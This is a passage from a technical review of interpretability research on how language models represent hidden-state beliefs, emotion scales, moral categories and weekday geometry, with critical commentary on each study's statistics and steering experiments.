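In Mess3, each belief implies a different prediction for the next letter, and a linear map converts one into the other. The readout might therefore recover only the prediction the model was trained to make.

Shai and colleagues separated beliefs about the hidden state from next-token predictions using a process called random-random-XOR. It emits two random digits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The process has five hidden states and 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same next-token prediction. For example, the first digit of a group doesn't help to predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third.

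The readout failed at every individual layer, including the final one, where the activations only have to determine the next-token prediction. It worked when Shai and colleagues concatenated the activations from all the layers. The distances between every pair of decoded beliefs then matched the distances between the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched the distances between the correct next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. For Mess3, both matches were close.

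The 0.95 is less impressive than it looks, because the fit was optimized to match those positions. The result does show that the activations distinguish beliefs that lead to the same next-token prediction. It is weaker evidence of how the model arranges those beliefs, since with only 36 points, a fit could map unrelated clusters onto the right pattern. A linear code is also not inevitable, as Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves this task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

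### How a transformer approximates the update rule

The update rule computes each belief from the previous one, but a transformer processes all positions in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) explains how a one-layer transformer handles this for Mess3. Its attention part adds up a correction for each earlier token, each computed as if the other tokens had not occurred. The corrections shrink by a constant factor per step of distance, which was 0.55 in one version of the process. The resulting sums form a fractal with the wrong shape, which the feed-forward part then converts into nearly the right one.

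Piotrowski and colleagues saw both fractals using PCA, which doesn't use the beliefs as labels. Their final picture is therefore better evidence that the geometry belongs to the model than a regression would be.

The match may never become exact. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for ten times as long as Shai and colleagues, and one for a hundred times as long. The readout's error fell steadily for about 30 million steps, roughly as a power law. In the longest run, the error later rose again and began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that a transformer of finite size can't express the exact beliefs, so it comes near them during training and then settles on an approximation.

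### Several hidden variables at once

Real text depends on many hidden variables, and a joint distribution over them all quickly becomes too large to store. Five variables with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so their joint distribution needs 242 dimensions. Separate distributions for each variable need only 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions in total.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested which form transformers use. They ran five independent processes side by side and merged each set of five outputs into one of 432 tokens, so nothing in a token showed that it had parts. The correct beliefs again came from the known processes. Linear readouts recovered the beliefs about all five processes. About 11 dimensions held 95% of the variance in the activations, whereas the joint form would have needed 135. The subspaces for the five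 processes were nearly at right angles to each other.

Separate beliefs are sufficient only if the tokens don't link the variables. Shai and colleagues created such links by replacing some tokens with random ones. An observer who suspects that a token is noise has to doubt what it implies about all five variables together, and separate beliefs can't express this. The transformers still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions early in training, and used more later if the noise was heavy. In these processes, each variable's belief corresponds exactly to a prediction of its next output, so this experiment, unlike random-random-XOR, doesn't distinguish beliefs from predictions.

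Even with a theory, some choice of target space remains, because infinitely many HMMs can generate the same sequences and each has its own simplex. In the 2024 study, the expectation was that transformers would use the smallest simplex. For some processes, the most compact description is a state written in the mathematics of quantum theory rather than a list of probabilities, although nothing physically quantum is involved. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports that trained networks matched this geometry better than they matched beliefs from a conventional approximation, and that randomly initialised networks didn't produce it.

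### Random sequences in large language models

These small transformers saw one process throughout training, whereas a pre-trained language model has to work out an unfamiliar process from its prompt. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave long HMM sequences to Qwen-3-1.7B, an open model, without fine-tuning it. They calculated the correct beliefs from the true HMM settings, which the model never saw. A readout from 243 principal components was almost perfect from layer 1 onwards, and the decoded triangle contained a noisy version of the fractal.

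Success at such an early layer is a reason for caution, since the most recent tokens alone can reveal a lot about the hidden state. Dai and colleagues therefore changed the activations so that they decoded to the belief for a different sequence. In later layers, this moved the model's prediction as expected. In the first three layers, for an HMM whose state changed slowly, even replacing the whole activation did not. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, the readout scored well, but replacing the whole activation didn't move the prediction as expected at any layer. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models approximate the exact update from a limited window of recent tokens.

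In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) used a continuous version of the task. They gave Llama 3.2 1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a known mean and spread. After about 100 numbers, the model's next-number probabilities closely matched that distribution. The activations traced a smooth curve as the mean varied from 300 to 700, and another as the spread varied. A linear classifier identified which of nine means the distribution had with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last.

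The labels here are the generator's settings, which differ from a belief because a good observer should still be unsure of the mean after only ten numbers. Sarfati and colleagues compared the model with an ideal observer by switching the mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. An observer who assumes that the distribution never changes would estimate a mean of only 392 after 300 more numbers, because most of the numbers in the average would still be from before the switch. The model's mean moved to 700 much faster, while its spread first widened and then took about 300 tokens to settle. An observer who allowed for sudden changes would also adapt quickly, so the model isn't necessarily wrong. The correct belief depends on what the observer assumes about the process, and nobody knows what a pre-trained model assumes.

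### Planting a hidden variable in text

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) calculates correct beliefs for text that is closer to ordinary writing. A "teacher" model, Gemma 2 2B, generated documents while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight unrelated sparse autoencoder directions. The active direction was the hidden state. The eight states formed a ring, and at each token the state had a 95% chance of staying the same and otherwise moved to a neighbour. Because the teacher's probability for each token can be computed under each of the eight directions, the update rule gives the exact belief at every position.

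A new "student" model with 110 million parameters learned only from the text. A ridge readout of its beliefs reached an R² of 0.49, and the readout's most probable state was right 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the exact calculation. A second student, trained on text in which the state could jump to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same test documents, so most of the first student's score requires only recognising the eight kinds of text. The remaining 0.08 is the evidence that the first student also learned the ring. The two students scored the same in passages before the first change of state, where the ring doesn't help.

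Jerpelea also distinguishes the geometry of beliefs from the geometry of the states themselves, meaning the arrangement of their eight centroids. The centroids at first formed a perfect ring, but this could be an artefact, because activations just after a change may still contain traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour. When the analysis used only passages before the first change, the ring disappeared from the first two principal components but was still present in another plane, which accounted for 38% of the variance among the centroids. The true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders around a ring, but for the second student it did not.

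### Beliefs about a person's preferences

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026), the hidden variable is a traveller's fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the traveller prefers. After each round, a separate program uses Bayes' rule to calculate the correct probabilities of the traveller's possible preferences.

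Tsvilodub and colleagues compared two versions of Gemma 2 9B, one fine-tuned on the program's recommendations and the other on the travellers' true choices. They used softmax readouts and scored them by KL divergence, which measures the mismatch between two distributions and is 0 when they match perfectly. For beliefs after four rounds, the best scores were 0.25 for the version trained on recommendations and 0.40 for the version trained on true choices.

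They then fed the decoded beliefs into the program's own decision rule, which tests whether the beliefs are good enough to act on:

| Fine-tuned on | Model agrees with the program | Decoded beliefs plus decision rule agree |
|---|---|---|
| The program's recommendations | 84% | 86% |
| Travellers' true choices | 69% | 78% |

The second version contains information about preferences that its recommendations don't fully reflect. Interventions by Tsvilodub and colleagues support this. They injected activations typical of a particular preference and measured whether the recommendations correctly changed or stayed the same. Balanced accuracy was 77% for the first version and 52%, close to chance, for the second.

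### Searching ordinary text

Ordinary text has no known generator, so there is no correct distribution to fit or score against. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for triangles and tetrahedra in Gemma 2 9B without such a distribution. Levinson grouped sparse autoencoder latents with related directions, fitted a simplex to each group's activity and kept 13 candidates. One candidate seemed to have corners that corresponded to first-, second- and third-person writing.

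If a simplex represents a mixture, a position in it should predict the next token better than any single latent does. Five of the 13 candidates passed this test, either near the corners or in the interior, while all three groups made from random latents failed. But two separate features plotted together could also pass, because the test compares several coordinates with one number. Steering towards a corner was less conclusive, since the best candidate scored 0.42 and the random groups scored up to 0.36. Levinson considers the belief interpretation unconfirmed, and says confirming it will require datasets of natural text in which the correct position in the simplex is known.

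## What does it mean to decode a position on human rating scales?

Anyone who knows the rules of a hidden Markov model can calculate the correct belief, but many other concepts can only be measured by asking people. A readout of how pleasant the word "funeral" is, for example, predicts how pleasant people would say it is. The best-studied case uses two scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal runs from calm to activated. Anger is unpleasant and activated, sadness is unpleasant and calm, and contentment is pleasant and calm.

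### Where the scales come from

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) traces the scales to Charles Osgood's studies of word meaning in the 1950s. People rated words on scales between pairs of opposites, and two of the main factors behind their answers were evaluation and activity. In 1977, James Russell and Albert Mehrabian published ratings of 151 emotion terms by 300 people. In 1980, Russell proposed the circumplex, in which emotions form a circle on the valence–arousal plane with neutral at the centre.

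*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) explains that some psychologists now prefer a V shape. People tend to rate both very pleasant and very unpleasant things as activating, so these are at the two tips of the V and neutral things are at the bottom.

Newer lists cover far more words. One has ratings of 13,915 English words on scales from 1 to 9, and the NRC-VAD lexicon has crowdsourced ratings of tens of thousands. A word's position is its average rating on each scale. Like the decoded point for "Paris", this average can hide a split. A valence of 5 could mean that everyone finds the word neutral, or that half find it pleasant and half unpleasant.

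Most studies of these readouts report a correlation, r, between decoded positions and ratings. Unlike R², r does not depend on the scale and offset of the decoded numbers, so a readout can have a high r without returning ratings in the right units. Squaring r gives the share of the variance in the ratings that the best straight-line conversion of the decoded positions would explain.

### Fitting two axes to 27 emotions

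Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, fitted a readout of both scales to Llama 3.1 8B in four steps:

1. They took texts from GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral". For each emotion, they averaged the activations at the last token of its texts and subtracted the average for neutral texts. This gave 27 emotion vectors.
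2. They asked the model itself to rate each of the 27 labels from −1 to 1 on both scales, using three different prompts, and averaged the answers.
3. They ran PCA on the emotion vectors and fitted a ridge regression from the leading components to the ratings.
4. They converted the two sets of weights into directions in activation space, scaled them to length 1 and made them perpendicular.

The first principal component alone correlated with valence at up to 0.89, while no single component exceeded 0.54 for arousal. With several components, the regression reached 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal.

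These last two figures measure the fit on the same 27 labels that were used to derive the axes. After centring, 27 vectors span at most 26 dimensions. If the ratings were random numbers, least squares on 10 components would explain 10/26 = 38% of their variance on average, which is a correlation of about 0.62. With 20 components, the correlation would be about 0.88. The ridge penalty lowers these figures, but Sun and colleagues don't report how many components they used or how well the fit predicts labels left out of it. The valence result is fairly safe because the correlation is nearly as high for a single component without any regression, but the rise from 0.54 to 0.87 for arousal is much more doubtful.

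The arousal ratings also have little variety. Llama gave only two of the 27 labels a negative arousal score: sadness (−0.60) and disappointment (−0.47). These two account for 58% of the variance in the arousal ratings. A readout that returned one value for these two labels and another for the other 25 would correlate with the ratings at 0.79. Sadness and disappointment are both unpleasant, and the list has no word like "serene" or "content" for pleasant calm.

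Sun and colleagues also found that the emotion vectors form a rough circle in the fitted plane. They measured circularity as the average distance from the fitted centre divided by the standard deviation of those distances. This ratio was 4.1 for Llama, 3.1 for Qwen3-8B and 2.8 for Qwen3-14B. Points spread evenly over a filled disc would give a ratio of 2.8, so the evidence for a ring is moderate in Llama and absent in the larger Qwen model.

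Even a perfect readout of these scales would leave out a lot. Llama's ratings for anger (−0.67, 0.87) and fear (−0.70, 0.80) are almost the same, so we couldn't tell from a vector decoded near those points whether a text is about someone who wants to attack or run away.

### The test on 44,728 words

The stricter test used human ratings of 44,728 words from the NRC-VAD lexicon. Sun and colleagues ran each word through Llama and projected its activation onto the two axes. At the best layers, the projections correlated with the ratings at 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal, so the valence axis explains about 50% of the variance in its ratings and the arousal axis about 5%.

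| Test | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| 27 labels used in the fit | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 44,728 words with human ratings | 0.71 | 0.23 |

Some of the drop is expected, because the emotion vectors came from whole comments and the test used single words. Sun and colleagues suggest that arousal depends on the situation, which a single word doesn't describe.

That can't be the whole explanation, because simpler methods predict arousal much better from single words. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) used GloVe, a set of static word vectors. Regressions fitted to the list of 13,915 rated words predicted the ratings with correlations of 0.73 for valence and 0.58 for arousal. Overfitting can explain very little of these correlations, because the regressions used at most 120 components for so many words.

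Language models' own word vectors also encode arousal. *Emo-H2A* (2026), a paper on controlling a robot's face from a model's activations, built each axis from lists of words at its two ends. With Chinese word lists, the axes in a small Qwen model had rank correlations with human ratings of 0.82 for valence and 0.80 for arousal. The paper's main test used words for which the scale was especially salient, which makes the task easier. The axes improved as the lists grew, up to about 50 words.

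The 0.23 is therefore weak evidence that Llama lacks a representation of arousal. More likely, the 27 labels, hardly any of them calm, were not enough to find the arousal direction.

### Human ratings instead of the model's own

Sun and colleagues repeated the fit with human ratings of the 27 labels. The correlation for valence stayed at 0.97, and that for arousal rose in all three models, from 0.87 to 0.95 in Llama, from 0.79 to 0.83 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.81 to 0.87 in Qwen3-14B. They conclude that the models have learned to give ratings that agree with people's. This could be because the models represent emotions as people do, or because their training text included published ratings and many descriptions of what emotions are like.

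The two fits also show how well 27 labels determine each axis. The valence axes from human and model ratings had a cosine similarity above 0.90 at every layer. For arousal, Sun and colleagues report only that the similarity was above 0.65, so two arousal axes could both fit the labels well and still point up to 49° apart.

### Steering the tone of a text

To test whether the axes affect what Llama writes, Sun and colleagues added vectors from the plane to its activations while it answered 130 emotionally neutral prompts, such as "Describe someone opening a letter". A separate model, trained on human ratings, scored the valence and arousal of each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the changes they report for each direction.

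| Direction of steering | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | +0.75 | +0.49 |
| Unpleasant | −0.73 | +0.22 |
| Activated | negligible | +0.50 |
| Calm | negligible | −0.16 |

Steering along the valence axis changes valence, as expected, but it also changes arousal. Steering towards "pleasant" raised arousal as much as steering towards "activated" did. The two axes are perpendicular in activation space, so perpendicular directions don't guarantee separate effects on the text. Sun and colleagues attribute the change in arousal to the pattern behind the V shape, in which people rate strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant language as more activating than neutral language. The scoring model learned from such ratings, so it would inherit the pattern.

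Steering towards "calm" had the smallest effect, perhaps because of the lack of calm labels. The valence changes also come from the strongest steering, which can damage the text. In the paper's other experiments, 84–94% of Llama's outputs were abnormal when it was steered in the unpleasant direction at the same strength.

### Anthropic's study of 171 emotion concepts

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used a much longer list of emotions and found the main axes without any ratings. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character experiences one of 171 emotions, with 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics. They then ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations for each emotion from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. They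 subtracted the average over all the emotions to get one vector per emotion. From these vectors they removed the directions that explained half the variance in a set of emotionally neutral transcripts, since these directions probably had nothing to do with emotion.

The first two principal components of the 171 vectors explained 26% and 15% of the variance. Across the 45 emotions that are also in Russell and Mehrabian's list, the first component correlated with human ratings of pleasure at 0.81, and the second with ratings of arousal at 0.66. These correlations are better evidence than the fits to 27 labels, because the ratings weren't used to construct the axes. Sofroniew and colleagues treated the result as a sanity check on their vectors. They didn't find it surprising, and expected that a simple text-embedding model might show similar structure.

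About 60% of the variance lies outside the two components, so a valence–arousal readout misses most of what distinguishes the vectors from one another.

Individual emotion vectors also affected the model's choices. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between pairs of activities and turned the choices into Elo scores, as in chess rankings. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. The experiment didn't test the two axes themselves.

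### Whose emotion is it?

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point, which may be the user's, a fictional character's or the assistant's. A position on these scales therefore does not necessarily show the model's mood. They wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from that of a suitable reply. In these prompts, readings at the end of the user's message and just before the reply had a correlation of only 0.11.

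They also looked for a lasting emotional state by training a classifier on dialogues in which a character's emotion was sometimes hidden or unrelated to the topic. It identified the correct emotion out of 15 in 39–83% of held-out cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% by chance. But when they applied it to ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages had little recognisable emotion. They suspect it had learned quirks that the training and held-out dialogues shared.

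Sofroniew and colleagues state that their results do not imply that language models have any subjective experience of emotions. Anthropic's summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), says that "none of this tells us whether language models actually feel anything".

### A permutation test

Choi and Weber tested the match with human ratings in two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. They prompted each model to name the emotion in GoEmotions comments and kept the activations from correct answers. For every pair of emotions, they trained a classifier to tell the two apart and used its accuracy as the distance between them. Multidimensional scaling, described earlier for calendar dates, turned these distances into a two-dimensional map.

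The axes of such a map are arbitrary, so Choi and Weber rotated and rescaled it to fit human valence and arousal ratings as closely as possible. This can make even a meaningless map appear to match the ratings, so they also shuffled the emotion labels 2,000 times and repeated the alignment each time. The real labels fitted significantly better than the shuffled ones in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers, 17 of Mistral's 32 (including the last 14), and 34 of the 80 layers in the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

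At the usual 5% threshold, about two of Gemma's 36 layers would pass by chance. But neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their results are not independent. A map that matched the ratings only on valence could also beat most of the shuffles, so the test is weak evidence about arousal.

The maps looked like a V, with neutral at the bottom and the pleasant and unpleasant emotions on separate arms. Sun and colleagues had found a rough circle using the same collection of comments, but they used different models and axes and left the neutral category out of their plot, so the two results don't directly conflict.

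### Replications in open-weight models

Two groups repeated Anthropic's procedure on models anyone can download. Hollowell regenerated all 205,200 stories with Claude and ran them through Gemma 2 27B, a base model not trained as an assistant. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) used smaller sets of stories written by the two models they studied, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B.

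| Model | Valence (first component) | Arousal (second component) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.76 | 0.45 |

The last two rows show the best layer for stories written by Gemma, so their values may be slightly high by chance. Hollowell's figures are also uncertain because they are based on 45 emotions. Their 95% intervals are 0.54–0.85 for valence and 0.48–0.80 for arousal, and each contains Claude's corresponding value.

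Valence clearly replicates, but arousal depends on the texts and on the list of emotions. When van der Ben and colleagues used stories written by Apertus, neither model's arousal correlation exceeded 0.21. They suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity. Hollowell cut the list from 171 emotions to random sets of 27 and repeated the PCA, and the median arousal correlation fell to 0.43. This probably explains why Sun and colleagues found no single component for arousal. The principal components depend on the list of emotions as well as the model, so Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated, even though its correlation at the main layer was almost identical to Claude's.

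Details of the method can matter more than the choice of model. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) compared the similarities among 21 emotions in five families of small models and found rank correlations of 0.74–0.92 between models. But when the vectors came from text that the models generated, changing settings such as the number of prompts, the layer and the token position cut the agreement to 0.02–0.03. A mismatch between two studies may therefore be due to their methods rather than their models.

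### Angles between moral categories

Emotions have published coordinates to test against, but many human categories have only a theory of how they group. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied the six categories of Moral Foundations Theory: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each category, Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate yes-no probe on OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones, then used the angles between the six probes' weight vectors to describe how the model organises morality.

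The probes' average cosine similarity was 0.26 at a representative layer. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this as six distinct categories with something in common. Probes trained in the same way for six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic, averaged only 0.013.

The comparison depends heavily on the neutral text. Suppose six unrelated concepts and the neutral text have centroids of length 1, all at right angles. If each probe's direction is its concept's centroid minus the neutral one, each direction has a squared length of 2 and any two have an inner product of 1, so their cosine is 0.5. The concepts seem related only because their probes share neutral text. When Reblitz-Richardson compared six non-moral concepts with one shared set of neutral statements, the average cosine was 0.53. The moral probes avoid this because every moral sentence has its own neutral counterpart, matched for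 length, structure and topic.

The similarity between the moral categories could still come from emotion. Statements about cruelty and betrayal are unpleasant as well as moral, and Reblitz-Richardson notes that separating the two would require a set of emotional but non-moral concepts. The angles also depend on the method. Directions computed from differences between averages had a mean cosine of 0.41, compared with 0.22 for probe weights. Probe weights partly serve to cancel noise, so the angle between two weight vectors may not be the angle between the concepts.

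The theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty form one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. There are only ten ways to split six categories into two groups of three, so even a perfect match would have a p-value of 0.10. The observed p-values were 0.40–0.80. The model showed no sign of the predicted groups, but the test could not have given a significant result at the usual 5% threshold.

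### Human structure, human text or the fit?

A model could match human ratings for any of three reasons: the researcher fitted the readout to those ratings, the model learned the statistics of human writing, or models and people share a way of organising emotions.

The fit can't explain the valence results, because Anthropic's study and its replications found the valence axis without using ratings. It could explain much of the 0.87 for arousal. Researchers using unsupervised methods still have to choose the emotions, the texts and the layer, and the arousal results are sensitive to all three.

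Word statistics explain a lot of the match with human ratings. The people who rate "funeral" as unpleasant share a culture with the people who write about funerals, so ratings and text should agree even for a very simple model. Hollowell measured this by averaging Gemma's input vectors for the words in each story, before any layer had processed them. The valence correlation was 0.48, compared with 0.72 at the main layer. The arousal correlation was 0.18, compared with 0.67 at the main layer, so most of the arousal axis comes from processing in the layers.

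*A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) replaced the content words in its emotion stories with nonsense words and kept the grammar. The resulting valence axis could no longer separate positive from negative film reviews. This rules out an axis based on the stories' format, but it doesn't show whether the model relies on individual words or on the situations they describe, since the nonsense words remove both.

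Separating those two requires a passage whose words and situation disagree. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote a message in which a user feels great, has no more pain and has just taken a dose of the painkiller Tylenol. Changing the dose from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg made the "terrified" vector more active in the later layers, even though the cheerful wording stayed the same. A fixed valence for each word can't produce that difference, so the model must combine the number with its context. But it may not combine them as people do. To test this directly, researchers could ask people to rate the valence and arousal of many such passages, then compare the decoded positions with those ratings instead of with ratings of single words.

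## Do points between the known examples mean anything?

An average of human ratings can fall anywhere on its scale, so a decoded valence of 5.3 is easy to interpret. Many other concepts have only a few known values, and a curve or plane fitted through those values passes through points in between. For example, a curve through the seven weekday centroids has a point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. That point could represent midnight or doubt between the two days, or it could mean nothing if no text produces an activation there.

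We can't use the quality of the fit to choose between these readings, because only the seven centroids come from the model, and the rest of the curve comes from the formula that joins them. *Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) uses the term "continuous manifold assumption" for the belief that every point on such a curve has a meaningful value.

Text is made of discrete tokens, which is a reason to doubt that points between the known examples mean anything. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) argues that smooth interpolation is natural for the pixels of an image but not for tokens, which come from a finite list. For example, no token lies between "Tuesday" and "Wednesday". But after the first layer, an activation also depends on the surrounding text, so it could still vary gradually from one day to the next.

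### Steering along a fitted curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues moved Llama 3.1 8B's activations along such curves in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026). They asked the model addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is two days after Monday?" They took the activation at the prompt's last token at layer 28 of 32, reduced it to 64 principal components, and averaged the activations that shared a correct answer. They joined these centroids with a cubic spline, a smooth curve that passes through each of them. The curve is a closed loop for weekdays and months and an open line for letters and ages.

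They drew a second curve through the model's outputs. For weekdays, an output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. The distance between two such lists p and q is the Hellinger distance:

d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

The distance between two lists of probabilities, p and q, is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If p gives Tuesday 90% and Wednesday 10%, and q gives the reverse, the distance is 0.63. The second curve represents the model's natural behaviour, although a formula also fills the gaps between the averages on this curve.

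To steer from centroid a to centroid b in a straight line, one uses the points (1 − t)a + tb, with t running from 0 to 1. Manifold steering changes the position along the curve instead:

s((1 − t)u_a + t u_b)

Here s(u) is the point on the curve at position u, and u_a and u_b are the positions of the two centroids. Suppose Tuesday is at position 2 and Friday at position 5. The midpoint along the curve is s(3.5), which lies between Wednesday and Thursday. The midpoint of the straight line is the average of the Tuesday and Friday centroids, which lies deep inside the ring, far from every day's centroid.

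Manifold steering moved the probability through neighbouring values in order, while straight-line steering made it jump between values that aren't neighbours. With straight-line steering, unrelated tokens also sometimes became more probable than any possible answer near the midpoint. The correlations in the table compare distances between activations with distances along the output curve. The departure is the sum of the outputs' distances from the output curve over 50 steps, so lower is better.

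| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Departure, manifold steering | Departure, straight-line steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. For letters and ages, Wurgaft and colleagues joined the centroids in their known order. Even if the 91 age centroids were scattered at random in both spaces, the path between two ages would get longer in each space with every year between them, so the two path lengths would correlate almost perfectly.

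The steering results are better evidence, but the two methods changed different amounts of the activation. Manifold steering replaced 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation, while straight-line steering replaced the whole activation. This could explain some of the difference in departure.

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. Starting from a straight line, they searched for activations that would make the outputs follow the output curve. The activation curve matched the resulting paths better than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 versus 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 versus 0.24 for ages. So the curved shape isn't only a product of fitting a spline to activations.

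Goodfire's *manifold steering*, a plain-language account of the research, describes seven weekday clusters in a rough circle. A step along the fitted path shifts probability from one weekday to its neighbour, so halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday the model divides its answer between the two. This intermediate output does not require an intermediate value of the concept, such as a new kind of day between Tuesday and Wednesday.

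One of the experiments does involve a continuous quantity. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next video frame of a car in a valley, and fitted a curve to the network's activations for different car positions. Steering along the curve produced frames in which the car moved smoothly uphill. Steering along a straight line produced frames in which the car became blurred or ambiguous and then jumped to the end. These frames are more convincing than the correlation of 0.99 between the activation curve and the output curve, because Wurgaft and colleagues calculated the "output" probabilities from the activation's distances to points on the activation curve, so the two curves are not independent. Since the car can be anywhere in the valley, a point between two known positions on the curve should represent a position between them, and the frames confirm that it does.

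A follow-up suggests that the spline is only one of several usable paths. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, used the same four tasks but learned the geometry from differences between outputs, without labelled centroids or a known order. By the departure measure, their paths did 12 times better than the baselines on weekdays and 2.4 times better on months, but worse on letters and ages. They claim that a smooth approximation is useful for steering, but not that a true smooth manifold exists, because their data are "finite and clustered". If different curves through the same clusters all work, we can't use successful steering to tell which points between the clusters belong to the concept.

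### Seven plateaus on the weekday circle

Gupta and colleagues published their reply in October 2026. They fitted the same kind of spline to weekdays but changed the activation much earlier, at the weekday's token in layer 2. They wrote 20 ordinary sentence templates, such as "On Monday, she missed her train", used each with all seven days, and measured the effect at the end of the sentence.

In Llama 3.1 8B, equal steps around the ring changed the output very little near each day and a lot between days. The late-layer activation followed the same pattern. This unevenness grew from layer to layer, so the final conversion to words can't be its only cause.

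They also measured sensitivity directly. Changing the layer-2 activation by a tiny vector δ changes the layer-28 activation by approximately Jδ, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives. The square root of the sum of J's squared entries measures sensitivity to changes in all directions together. Across the ring and the area around it, this number had seven low points, one at each day of the week. The low regions extended inwards and outwards from the days like the spokes of a wheel.

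Earlier research found that activations from real text tend to lie where small changes to them have little effect. This suggests that the model's activations normally lie on the seven spokes rather than in the gaps between them.

The size of the effect depends on which directions one counts. Across all directions, Llama was only 1.12 times as sensitive between the days as at them, but for movement along the ring it was 3.71 times as sensitive. For Mistral 7B the ratios were 1.30 and 6.68. For GPT-2 XL they were 1.01 and 1.34, so the seven low points in that model appear only for movement along the ring, and weakly.

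The weekday names in the vocabulary could produce seven steps by themselves, since the model can't output a word between "Tuesday" and "Wednesday". When Gupta and colleagues excluded all weekday names from the output, the pattern became weaker, but seven peaks remained. They caution that nobody fully understands these plateaus or knows whether low sensitivity reliably identifies the activations that real text produces. A more direct test is to look for texts whose activations lie between the days.

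### Clock times and uncertain days

Adding a time of day to a weekday is the obvious way to write text that might fall between two days. In 2024, Engels and colleagues saw phrases such as "very late on Tuesday" shift the representation towards the next day. Gupta and colleagues later tested this with 22 clock hours in sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}".

They reproduced the shift, with early times moving the activation towards the previous day and late times towards the next. But the largest shift was 6.30°, while neighbouring days are 44.33–59.81° apart. If each day filled its share of the circle from midnight to midnight, the earliest and latest times would lie about 26° either side of the day's centre, roughly four times the largest shift. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

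The model represents the hour, but 99.8% of the variation among the hours' centroids lay outside the plane of the weekday ring. The first principal component mostly separated the hours, and the second and third contained the weekdays.

Steering confirmed that the small shift along the ring doesn't encode the time. For prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", Gupta and colleagues moved the weekday's activation halfway to the next or previous day. This changed the predicted time by about a minute, whereas on a continuous weekly clock it would change by 12 hours. A change of the same size off the ring, in the direction that separates late from early texts, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on its sign.

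The other possibility is that points between days represent uncertainty about which day is meant, since the average of two days lies between them and nearer the centre. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 prompts that gave different weights to two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and read the activation at the final full stop.

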